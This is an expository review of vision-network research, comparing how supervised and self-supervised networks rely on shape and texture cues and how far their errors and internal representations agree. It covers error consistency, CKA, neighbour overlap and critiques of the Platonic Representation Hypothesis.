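Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by weakening one cue at a time and recording how much of its accuracy each classifier kept. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces. A six-by-six grid also disrupted local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. The test had 50 photographs for each of the 16 categories. Each of the twenty human participants saw only one version of any photograph and answered by clicking on a written category name.

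The table gives the accuracy on altered images as a share of the same classifier's accuracy on the originals:

| Classifier | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
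| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

EfficientNet and ConvNeXtV2 are more recent convolutional networks. CLIP, which learned from photographs paired with text, has the profile closest to that of people.

The 28% is hard to explain if a ResNet-50 recognises objects mainly by texture. Each piece in the six-by-six grid is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its surface pattern, so shuffling the pieces should barely affect a classifier that uses only texture. The network did much better with the three-by-three grid, whose larger pieces can hold an ear or a wheel. It seems to use small-scale structure, including short contours as well as surface patterns, and to depend much less on how the parts fit together.

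The 80% and the 28% are not directly comparable, though, because the filter and the shuffle did not remove their targets equally well. Burgert and colleagues checked both alterations on 800 ImageNet photographs. By their measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed more of the texture might have hurt the network's performance more. Shuffling also creates straight edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

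Networks of that generation do mostly classify cue-conflict images by texture. A ResNet-50 with basic training also depends on texture more than people do, losing a fifth of its accuracy when texture is weakened, while people lose about 2%. The evidence no longer supports the stronger claims that texture is the main cue for these networks on ordinary photographs, or that the convolutional architecture biases them towards it. With newer training, which uses stronger augmentations and a longer schedule, the same architecture keeps 62% of its accuracy when local shape is removed, instead of 28%.

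The cues a network relies on also depend on its training images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on medical images and on aerial and satellite images, using the same basic procedure. The medical networks relied more on colour than networks for ordinary photographs did, and the aerial and satellite networks relied most on texture. One would expect this if networks use whatever distinguishes the classes in their data. Fields and residential areas differ more in pattern than in outline, so texture may well be the intended feature in such a task.

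### A measure of shared errors

Two networks can both prefer texture and still fail on different photographs. Accuracy doesn't reveal this, because two classifiers that are each right on 70% of the images may share all of their errors or hardly any. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore introduced error consistency, which measures whether two classifiers are wrong on the same images more often than they would be by chance.

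Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of the two classifiers. If their errors were independent, they would be both right or both wrong on a share of the images equal to

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Let c_obs be the share on which they actually are both right or both wrong. Error consistency is then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters, can also measure whether two classifiers succeed and fail on the same inputs. It is 1 if the classifiers always succeed and fail together, 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that.

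Suppose two classifiers are each right on 70 of 100 images. Both are right on 60, both are wrong on 20, and exactly one is right on the other 20, so they agree on 80. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 9 images instead of 20.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ using a simple model in which one classifier sometimes copies another and otherwise answers independently. When the two are equally accurate, κ equals the probability of copying, so a κ of 0.52 is what you would see if the second classifier copied the first on 52% of the images.

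Two classifiers can have a positive κ without sharing a cue. Suppose half of the images are easy and half are hard, and each classifier is right on 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Within each half, their errors are independent. Both classifiers then have an overall accuracy of 70%, and they agree on 70.5% of the images, which gives a κ of about 0.30. The formula corrects for the classifiers' overall accuracy but not for differences in difficulty between images.

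Error consistency also counts two networks as agreeing when they give different wrong answers for the same image, such as "camel" and "boat" for a cow. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues call consistent errors necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Comparing the networks' internal representations requires a separate measurement, such as centred kernel alignment.

Differences in accuracy limit how high κ can be. A classifier that is right on 90% of the images and one that is right on 60% would agree on 58% by chance and can agree on at most 70%, so their κ cannot exceed about 0.29. Klein and colleagues point out that people tend to be closer to one another in accuracy than to networks. Part of the gap between human-human and human-network consistency therefore comes from this limit. Because the limit can only lower κ, it doesn't undermine findings of high agreement between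 networks.

Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen supervised convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and found that they agreed with one another more than people did. The highest κ on drawings made by an edge detector was 0.793, between an 18-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet, which connect their layers differently. Networks that fail on the same images are also poor backups for one another. On cue-conflict images, κ averaged 0.331 between people and 0.068 between a ResNet-50 and a person.

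### Eight contrastive networks and 24 supervised ones

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained with and without labels. They compared eight self-supervised networks with 24 supervised ones, from AlexNet to recent ResNets, and with human answers from over 130,000 trials in earlier experiments. The self-supervised networks all used contrastive learning. Five were trained with InsDis, MoCo, MoCoV2, PIRL and InfoMin, and the other three were SimCLR networks of different widths.

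Researchers had good reasons to expect self-supervised networks to differ from supervised ones. Earlier studies had reported that some self-supervised networks matched brain recordings better, or reproduced human judgements of gloss. Contrastive training with augmentations might also make a network less sensitive to other alterations.

One set of tests degraded the images in twelve ways, such as adding noise, blurring them or reducing the contrast. The accuracy of the self-supervised networks fell within the range of the supervised ones, and both were less accurate than people. The exception was SimCLR, which did much better on images with random noise in every pixel, images with low contrast, and images whose coarse structure had been filtered out. Its training had included random crops and flips, colour changes and blur, but none of these three degradations.

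Geirhos and colleagues also examined which categories the classifiers confused. As the noise increased, people spread their errors more or less evenly over the categories, while each network increasingly gave one answer to everything. For a supervised ResNet-50 that answer was "knife", and for InsDis, MoCoV2 and the widest SimCLR network it was "clock". Since the self-supervised networks did this too, the researchers concluded that supervised training doesn't cause it. But they compared only four networks, and error consistency could not detect the difference between answering "knife" and answering "clock".

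The result that gave the paper its title came from cue-conflict images, edge drawings and silhouettes. The average κ between people was 0.32. The κ between a supervised and a self-supervised network was just as high as between two networks trained the same way, and much higher than between a network and a person, so knowing whether a network had learned with labels didn't help predict which images it would get wrong. A shared preference for texture could explain this agreement on the cue-conflict images, but less easily on the edge drawings and silhouettes, where little texture remains.

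Most of the self-supervised networks had a strong texture bias. SimCLR followed texture less often, in 58.3% to 61.2% of its decisions, but so did Inception-V3, a supervised network, at 60.7%. No network of either kind preferred outlines nearly as strongly as humans do.

Geirhos and colleagues took the results as evidence that the two kinds of training lead to similar strategies, at least for the contrastive methods of the time. Geirhos was more tentative in a talk that December. He said he knew of no principled reason for the agreement and called the findings "just a snapshot in time".

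### What else the networks had in common

Both groups of networks in the comparison used labels, the supervised ones in every layer and the self-supervised ones only in the last. The self-supervised networks needed this last layer, a linear probe, to assign images to classes. Geirhos and colleagues trained the probes for five of the eight self-supervised networks on ImageNet's labels. They obtained the SimCLR networks ready-made, but these too must have had a classifier trained with labels to choose among ImageNet's classes.

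In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the probe, which served as the last layer, alone determined whether a self-supervised network's answers relied on the digit or the photograph. Contrastive networks might therefore represent outlines well and still give texture-based answers, because the probe learned from photographs that could be classified by texture alone.

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used a simulation to show that different representations can become hard to tell apart by their answers once each has its own fitted linear layer. They fitted a linear transformation to each of twenty vision networks so that it predicted which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out. They then generated artificial answers from one of the networks, refitted all twenty from scratch, and checked whether the network that had produced the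 answers predicted them best. The success rate rose with more data but never reached 80%, even with millions of answers; guessing would be right 5% of the time. The task was to predict similarity judgements, so the result is only an analogy for tests in which networks name objects.

The probe doesn't remove every difference, since SimCLR still stood out when tested with one. An experiment could measure the probe's influence by fitting several probes to the same contrastive representation, some using ordinary photographs and others using photographs whose textures no longer predict the label. If the errors differed a lot between the two groups, the probe would account for much of the agreement.

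All eight self-supervised networks were also ResNet-50s. Their shared architecture is a limited concern, because the supervised networks agreed with one another despite having many different architectures. The training images are a more plausible reason for the similarity, since all of the networks had learned from ImageNet. Two networks flexible enough to learn the same easy cues from the same images may end up with similar decision rules even if their loss functions differ.

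Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on supervised networks in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They computed the error consistency between a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and four other networks. Three were trained on the same photographs but had different architectures: VGG-16, an older convolutional network; ViT-S, a small vision transformer; and BagNet-9, which can use only small local features. The fourth was another ResNet-50, trained on a version of ImageNet that replaces the textures of the photographs with those of paintings.

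| Compared with the ResNet-50 | Sketches | Painted textures | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same photographs | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S, same photographs | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, same photographs | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50, painted photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

Changing the photographs reduced the agreement more than replacing the ResNet with a VGG network or a transformer did, although on silhouettes the difference is tiny. The low values for BagNet-9 also fit the idea, since a network can't share a cue it can't detect. But some of the numbers, including the 0.09, exaggerate the effect. A network trained on painted photographs should be much more accurate on images with painted textures than one that has never seen any, and that gap in accuracy lowers the maximum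 possible κ.

The two ResNet-50s in this comparison learned the same categories, so sharing labels is not enough to make networks fail on the same images. But the result doesn't show at which stage the photographs matter. The probes on the contrastive networks learned from ImageNet's photographs as well as its labels, so the shared cues could have come from the representation, the probe, or both.

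The 2021 paper was more conclusive about SimCLR. SimCLR's robustness to noise could have come from its contrastive loss or from its augmentations, which differed from those of ordinary supervised training. Geirhos and colleagues tested supervised networks of two widths trained with SimCLR's augmentations and found them as robust to the degraded images as SimCLR, so the robustness came from the augmentations rather than the absence of labels. An earlier study by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith had similarly found that augmentations influenced texture bias more than either the architecture or the training objective did.

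Matching the augmentations therefore made the two kinds of training look even more alike. There are three main possible explanations for the shared errors. Any flexible learner may find the same easy cues in the photographs, the label-trained last layer may select the same cues from different representations, or some altered images may be hard for all networks, for unrelated reasons. All three could be true at once. The third explanation can't extend to people, since they fail on different images.

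### Later measurements

The first comparison measured shared errors on only three sets of images. In the older experiments with degraded images, different people had seen different images, which ruled out comparing their errors image by image. For the 2021 paper, Geirhos and colleagues collected new answers by showing the same images to several people. Together with the existing answers for edge drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, the benchmark contained 85,120 trials from 90 participants. It covered 17 sets of altered images and 52 networks, but the self-supervised networks were still the same eight.

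On sketches, almost all of the networks formed a single cluster of highly consistent errors, whether they were supervised, contrastive or transformers. The averages over all 17 sets also allow a comparison between contrastive and supervised networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture:

| Network | Training | Accuracy on altered images | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first copy | labels | 0.559 | 0.208 |
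| ResNet-50, second copy | labels | 0.545 | 0.178 |
| SimCLR, standard width | contrastive | 0.596 | 0.179 |
| MoCoV2 | contrastive | 0.571 | 0.177 |
| InfoMin | contrastive | 0.571 | 0.168 |
| MoCo | contrastive | 0.502 | 0.149 |
| PIRL | contrastive | 0.489 | 0.141 |
| InsDis | contrastive | 0.468 | 0.138 |

The second copy had ordinary supervised training and was the control for a separate experiment. Its consistency with people differs from the first copy's by 0.03, and SimCLR's differs by about as much. The older contrastive methods scored lower on both measures. These results give no sign that training without labels made the errors more like people's, and if anything the older methods made them slightly less so.

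A regression over all 52 networks gave a similar result. Networks trained on more images than ImageNet contains were clearly more consistent with people, while the training objective had no significant effect of its own. The effect of the objective did depend significantly on dataset size. But all eight contrastive networks had learned from ImageNet alone, so this result presumably depends on CLIP, or on a few other networks that don't fit neatly into either group.

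The networks that left the common cluster were trained on far more images. CLIP, trained on 400 million images, and SWSL, trained on 940 million, made some of the most human-like errors on sketches. On these images, some networks' errors matched those of people better than those of standard networks for the first time. SWSL has a conventional convolutional architecture, so a transformer wasn't necessary, and neither were captions. Geirhos and colleagues also used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but its behaviour hardly improved on any measure, so better labels didn't explain CLIP's results. More data wasn't always enough. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was the most accurate network on the altered images, but its κ with people was only 0.169.

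Klein and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals that earlier papers had left out for the benchmark. They found that the gap between people and networks holds up, but that many of the reported differences between networks are not statistically significant. Even with 400 images and a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval for a single pair of classifiers spans about 0.2.

That is also a problem for claims that the two kinds of network behave alike. The original comparison used 160 edge drawings and 160 silhouettes, so it could have missed a moderate difference between supervised and contrastive networks. Averaging over many pairs of networks helps less than it seems to, because all the pairs were tested on the same images. The 1,280 cue-conflict images provide better evidence. The two kinds of network clearly shared far more errors than chance predicts, and far more than either shared with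 people, but the results do not rule out some effect of the type of training.

Scores on these tests also depend on procedural details unrelated to training. Wolff and colleagues report that blurring the test images raises the shape bias of a large CLIP network from 60% to 96%. A difference in shape bias between two networks may therefore partly reflect how much fine detail reaches each one.

The similarity between supervised networks and contrastive ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet has held up, and matching the augmentations removed the main exception. It is not yet clear whether the similarity extends to current self-supervised networks. Many of these are transformers trained on far larger collections, often by predicting hidden parts of an image instead of matching altered copies. The recent behavioural studies concentrate on other kinds of network. Klein and colleagues reanalysed existing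 benchmark data, Burgert and colleagues compared architectures and training recipes, and Wolff and colleagues tested supervised and semi-supervised networks along with versions of CLIP. CLIP learns without class labels, but people wrote the text that accompanies its images, so its results can't show what a network learns from images alone.

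## Comparisons of internal representations

Contrastive and supervised networks could fail on the same images because they represent the images in much the same way, or because probes trained on the same labelled photographs extract the same cues from different representations. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the networks' answers alone, so they also compare the representations directly, without fitting a probe.

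Researchers compare two networks' representations by looking at how each network relates the images to one another, for example whether both place a photo of a cow on a beach closer to photos of other cows or of other beaches. This pattern of relations is called the geometry of a representation. Comparing the representations number by number doesn't work, because the tenth number in one network has no counterpart in the other, and two networks can hold the same information ordered or combined differently.

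### Two measures of shared geometry

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes four steps:

1. Run the same n images through both networks and write the representations as matrices X and Y, with one row per image. The two matrices can have different numbers of columns.
2. Subtract each column's average from the column.
3. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each is a table of n × n numbers, and the entry for images i and j is large when that network represents the two images similarly.
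4. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables, add up the products, and divide by the largest value that this sum could have for tables of that size:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

The score is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. Rotating one of the representations or multiplying all of its numbers by a constant does not change the score.

CKA gives most weight to the properties along which a representation varies most, so it can miss a useful property that varies little. Suppose network A computes two numbers for each image. The first is 3 for grass and −3 for sand, and the second is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Network B computes only the first number. If the four combinations are equally common, the CKA between A and B is 9/√82, or about 0.99. Yet a probe on A can identify every animal, while a probe on B does no better than chance.

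Gwilliam and Shrivastava proposed a simpler measure, nearest-neighbour overlap, in *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (2022) to compare networks trained with and without labels. For each image, you find the k closest images in each representation, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by k. The score is the average over all images. If two networks share four of an image's ten nearest neighbours, that image contributes 0.4.

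In the example, overlap would reveal the difference that CKA misses. Nearly all of an image's neighbours in A show the same animal, but only about half of its neighbours in B do, so the overlap could be at most about one half. But overlap depends only on which images are neighbours. Two networks could sort photographs into the same tight groups and get a perfect score, even if one puts the wolves next to the dogs and the other next to the trucks.

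### A layer-by-layer comparison

In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) used linear CKA to compare SimCLR with supervised training. They trained three ResNet-50s with each method on CIFAR-10, using different random starting weights, and computed their representations of the 10,000 test images.

A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks in four groups. Each block computes a correction F(x) to its input x and passes on the sum, x + F(x). Grigg and colleagues compared the corrections separately from the sums.

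The corrections were alike only in the earliest layers, where both kinds of training probably produce the same simple detectors for edges and similar patterns. In later layers the corrections differed considerably, but the accumulated representations remained very similar through the middle of the network. Grigg and colleagues concluded that the two methods reach similar representations in different ways.

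Part of this similarity may come from the architecture. Each block adds to its input, so a resemblance in the early layers carries forward even if the later blocks of the two networks add entirely different things. This can't be the whole explanation, because the similarity was highest between layers at about the same depth. If the later layers were similar only because of the early resemblance, a middle layer of one network should match the early layers of the other about as well as it matches the middle ones.

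In the last group of blocks, the two kinds of network diverged quickly. Grigg and colleagues ran three tests to find out what was happening there:

- They fitted linear probes at every layer. The classes became steadily easier to separate in both kinds of network, including in the layers where the representations diverged.
- They altered the test images twice at random and computed the CKA between the two versions. SimCLR's representations became less sensitive to the alterations with depth, mostly in the last few layers. The supervised representations became more sensitive for most of the network's depth, and recovered slightly at the end, even though their alterations were milder.
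- They compared each layer with an idealised representation in which all images of a class are identical and all classes are equally far apart. Both networks moved towards it throughout, but the supervised network did so much faster in the last group.

The last layers therefore fit what the loss function rewards, which is insensitivity to augmentation in the self-supervised network and separation of the classes in the supervised one. Learning to match augmented copies also separated the classes, but learning the classes did not make the supervised network insensitive to augmentation.

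This experiment doesn't show that the labels alone caused the divergence, because the training also differed in other ways. SimCLR trained with strong augmentations for 1,300 passes through the data, while the supervised networks trained with ordinary crops and flips for 300. In the behavioural tests, supervised networks matched SimCLR's unusual robustness to noise once they trained with the same augmentations. The same control might also bring the last layers closer together, especially since insensitivity to augmentation is a large part of what sets SimCLR's last layers apart.

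### Differences among self-supervised methods

Grigg and colleagues compared one self-supervised method with supervised training, while Gwilliam and Shrivastava compared six, using ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The six were SimCLR, MoCo, SimSiam, DeepCluster, SwAV and Barlow Twins. DeepCluster and SwAV group similar images into clusters and train the network to predict each image's cluster. Barlow Twins trains the network to represent altered copies of an image similarly, while penalizing duplication among the numbers in a representation.

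Another study found the same broad pattern as Grigg and colleagues, in which the representations were fairly similar until the last layer and then differed substantially. But these differences did not follow the division between training with and without labels. The supervised network was more similar to DeepCluster than MoCo was to Barlow Twins, although MoCo and Barlow Twins both train without labels. This makes sense because DeepCluster invents a label for each image and then trains on those labels with the usual classification loss.

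Networks with similar representations also tended to have probes that made similar predictions. The self-supervised probes were all correct on the same 58% of the ImageNet validation images and all wrong on another 16%. Some were correct and others wrong on the remaining images, about a quarter of the total. Gwilliam and Shrivastava therefore object to treating SimCLR or MoCo as representative of self-supervised learning as a whole.

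By contrast, Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, found that CKA between networks trained with different self-supervised methods was high, and very similar to the CKA between runs of the same method. They compared SimCLR, VICReg (a method related to Barlow Twins) and two hybrids of SimCLR and VICReg. They trained each method three times, with the same architecture, the same augmentations and 100 passes through ImageNet, and tuned the settings until the methods performed about equally well.

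Garrido and colleagues attribute the low scores in the earlier study to differences in augmentations and in the projector, a small network placed on top of the representation during training and discarded afterwards. These details did vary, because Gwilliam and Shrivastava had downloaded most of their networks ready-made. They defended this choice by arguing that any common setting would favour some methods over others.

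The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gwilliam and Shrivastava had found that training settings can matter more than the method. SwAV with its full batch size and usual cropping was more like DeepCluster with the same settings than like SwAV with small batches. Training time mattered much less, and SimCLR networks trained for 100 to 1,000 passes through the data remained similar to one another. Garrido and colleagues chose methods whose losses they had shown to be closely related algebraically, and they included neither a clustering method nor a supervised network. Their result therefore shows that some label-free losses, but not necessarily all, lead to nearly the same geometry under the same training settings.

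Reconstructive training provides a stronger contrast. A masked autoencoder (MAE) is trained to fill in hidden patches of an image, not to match pictures that show the same thing. *Understanding contrastive versus reconstructive self-supervised learning of Vision Transformers* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2022) compared MAE with MoCo-v3 and DINO, which are both trained to match altered copies of the same image. All three networks were vision transformers of the same size, trained on ImageNet.

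MoCo-v3 and DINO had very similar representations except in the last three of their twelve blocks. MAE differed from both from the early layers onward. The first quarter of its layers resembled the first half of the other two networks, and the rest resembled their second half. The largest differences were in the normalisation layers and the attention layers, which determine how a transformer combines information from different patches.

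The networks' answers differed in the same way. Shekhar and colleagues fitted a probe to each network and scored the agreement between the networks' top answers on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.93 for MoCo-v3 and DINO, and 0.88 for MoCo-v3 and MAE. They also conclude that the two contrastive networks, MoCo-v3 and DINO, make similar errors. The evidence for that is weaker, because on images that both networks in a pair got wrong, the correlation between their ranked guesses was only a few hundredths for every pair.

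They then trained all the weights of the MAE network further, using ImageNet's labels. This made its layers very similar to those of MoCo-v3 trained without labels. A plausible reason is that telling classes apart and telling individual photographs apart are similar problems, while filling in missing patches requires details that both of the other tasks can discard. The comparison used one released network per method, each with its own training recipe, so some of the gap may again come from differences in training.

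These results limit how far the behavioural findings generalise. The eight self-supervised networks in the 2020 comparison all used contrastive learning. MAE may well make different errors, because it represents images quite differently from the contrastive networks that Shekhar and colleagues tested.

### The images used for the comparison

Both measures compare two networks on a particular set of images, so networks that use different cues can appear similar if those cues usually occur together in the images. Suppose one network represents only whether the animal is a cow or a camel, as +1 or −1, and another represents only the background, also as +1 or −1. When each representation is a single number, CKA is the square of the correlation between them. If cows and camels are equally common and the background matches the animal in 95 of 100 ordinary photographs, the correlation is 0.95 −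 0.05 = 0.9 and the CKA is 0.81. On images that pair animals and backgrounds at random, the CKA is 0.

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how much such scores depend on the images. They computed the CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, flowers, aircraft, textures and medical images. They then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another. A high correlation means that if model A is more like B than like C on the first dataset, the same is usually true on the second.

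The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the ordering of the pairs stays fairly consistent between datasets, but the scores often change. Pairs with intermediate average similarity varied the most, and those with very high or very low similarity varied the least. Aircraft photographs and medical images gave orderings unlike those of most other datasets.

The training objective affected this consistency more than architecture or model size did. Similarities among self-supervised models carried over best, and those involving supervised models carried over worst, especially between supervised models and models trained on images with text. The similarities among self-supervised models were the most consistent but not the largest, since the models trained on images with text were the most alike.

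Ciernik and colleagues suggest that models trained with categories or captions develop features specific to those categories, which behave unpredictably on images of other things. Models trained on images alone have no categories to specialise in. If this is right, a supervised and a self-supervised network could represent ImageNet images similarly but differ on images outside ImageNet's categories.

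There are more mundane explanations, some of which the paper raises. The self-supervised tasks vary widely, so some pairs of these models are very similar and others very different, and a correlation tends to be higher when the values cover a wider range. The researchers also took the self-supervised representations from a different kind of layer, which may be further from the model's final decision. Objective and training data are also hard to separate in this collection, because only the models trained with text used the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was supervised.

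Ciernik and colleagues also compared how similar two models' representations were with how much their accuracy differed. On datasets covering a single kind of object, such as flowers, accurate models had similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. The researchers think varied photographs offer more context, so models can succeed in more than one way. Telling flowers apart requires fine distinctions, which leaves fewer ways to succeed.

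### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks become more alike as they become more capable, whatever their architecture, training task or type of data. They reasoned that all data come from the same world, so capable networks converge on the same statistical model of it. If this were true, the absence of labels would matter less as networks improved.

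Much of the evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models. A vision model processes photographs, a language model processes their captions, and researchers check whether photographs with similar representations in the vision model have captions with similar representations in the language model. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest similarity score. These scores were higher for more capable language models.

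Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two things raise large models' scores under this procedure even when the representations have nothing in common. One is the models' width, which is how many numbers a layer computes for each input, and the other is the search for the best pair of layers.

**Width.** Imagine two representations made of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. There are n images, and each representation has d numbers per image. On the diagonal of K, where each image meets itself, the entries are about d. Elsewhere they are positive or negative at random, and their squares average d. The same is true of L. When you multiply the tables entry by entry, the n diagonal entries contribute about n × d², and the rest mostly cancel. The sum of squares in either table is about n × d² + n² × d. So

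CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n)

When the width equals the number of images, two unrelated representations have a CKA of about 0.5. This is only because, in both tables of image similarities, each image is more similar to itself than to any other.

Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. If the representations are unrelated, each of an image's k neighbours in one of them has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its neighbours in the other. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, the expected overlap is 10/999, or about 0.01, regardless of width. Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of images and texts, and the ratio of width to sample size ranged from 0.19 to 8:

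| Width divided by sample size | Chance level of CKA | Chance level of neighbour overlap (k = 10, n = 1,024) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The CKA values are for random numbers and two representations of equal width. In a trained network, many of the numbers in a layer are correlated, so the layer behaves like a narrower one and has a lower chance level, but the direction of the effect is the same.

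Scoring two models by their most similar pair of layers favours deeper models, because they have more pairs to search. The highest of many scores is higher than a typical one, even if all of them are noise. With independent, normally distributed scores, the best of 4 is on average about 1 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 16,384 about 4. Two models with 2 layers each have 4 pairs of layers, and two models with 128 layers each have 16,384. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but it does not disappear. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the representations with random numbers and finding that the highest CKA rose with the number of layers.

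The layer-by-layer comparisons of ResNet-50s are less vulnerable to both problems. Gwilliam and Shrivastava computed CKA on 10,000 images, and the last layer has 2,048 numbers per image, so the chance level is at most about 0.17 and is similar for every pair of networks. Grigg and colleagues used the whole grid of numbers from each layer, which is much wider. But the corrections and the accumulated results are equally wide, and only the accumulated results scored high, so width alone can't explain their finding.

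### Calibration and its results

Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling. They keep the images in order for one model and shuffle them for the other, which destroys any real correspondence but leaves the widths and the number of layers unchanged. They apply the same shuffle to all layers, search for the highest score again, and repeat this many times. Let τ be the value that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. The calibrated score is

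(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if this is negative. With an observed CKA of 0.6 and a τ of 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. For CKA, the correction for width closely matches a formula that other researchers had derived for that purpose.

They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, which measures how well one representation fits the other after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only very close pairs showed no similarity above chance, so the models' representations matched in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart those items are.

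Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, that capable networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim, because networks with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but not the reverse. Comparisons of video models with language models gave similar results, although only the larger video models showed the trend in neighbour overlap.

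The global trend may not have been an artefact, since a correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but not zero. Calibrating the maximum over layers can also remove real similarity. Suppose one pair of layers has an observed CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10, and another pair, which matches only by chance, has 0.55 for both. The highest score is 0.55 before shuffling and about 0.55 after, so the calibrated score is close to zero, even though the first pair alone would have scored (0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.44.

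Wide models with many layers have more opportunities for this to happen, so the procedure could flatten a real trend. Neighbour overlap is unaffected because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers. Some of the contrast between the two measures might therefore come from the calibration. One remedy would be to calibrate each pair of layers, then calibrate the maximum of the results. Gröger and colleagues tested only the first step and found, as one would expect, that scores still rose with the number of layers.

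*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) raises a different objection. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which items are related, whereas CKA is global and depends on how strongly they are related. Comparing the two can't show which of these differences matters, so the paper constructs a measure that is global but does not depend on distances.

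The measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all n items. The tree always has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two representations have in common. After the same calibration, this score also rose with model capability. Unrelated representations would share only about 2/n of the links, whatever their width, so the problem with the maximum hardly affects this result.

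However, the tree captures too little global structure to support the argument. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and one link can do this for at most two items, so at least half of the links connect nearest neighbours. Two representations that shared only their local neighbourhoods would still share much of the tree. To show agreement at a larger scale, one would have to examine the links between distant groups separately.

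You and colleagues also tested distances by giving less credit to a shared link when its length differs between the two representations. A parameter, also called τ but unrelated to the calibration threshold, sets how strict this is, and the credit is

exp(−|log(length in X / length in Y)| / τ)

after rescaling the distances. As they made the requirement stricter, the scores fell and the trend with capability flattened, both for neighbours and for the tree. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related and much less on the distances between them.

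At the strict settings, a link earns half credit only if the two lengths agree to within 0.7% (τ = 0.01) or 0.007% (τ = 0.0001). A trend measured in absolute scores will flatten when nearly all the scores are close to zero. Two copies of one network trained from different starting weights might also fail such a test, and comparing them would show how much agreement is realistic. Still, both groups, using quite different methods, find weak agreement on distances, so that part of the conclusion is fairly credible.

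None of this directly compares supervised with self-supervised networks. The study by Gröger and colleagues included both kinds of vision model, but compared each with language models. Two vision models can each share some neighbourhoods with a language model, but the neighbourhoods they share with it can differ.

### From shared geometry to shared cues

If two representations were identical except for a rotation, their CKA would be 1, and probes trained in the same way on the same labelled images could make the same decisions from either. Real scores are never that high, and in the example with grass and cows, a CKA of 0.99 was compatible with only one of the representations encoding the animal. A high score shows that the most prominent differences between images are the same for both networks, but the cue that a probe relies on may not be among them.

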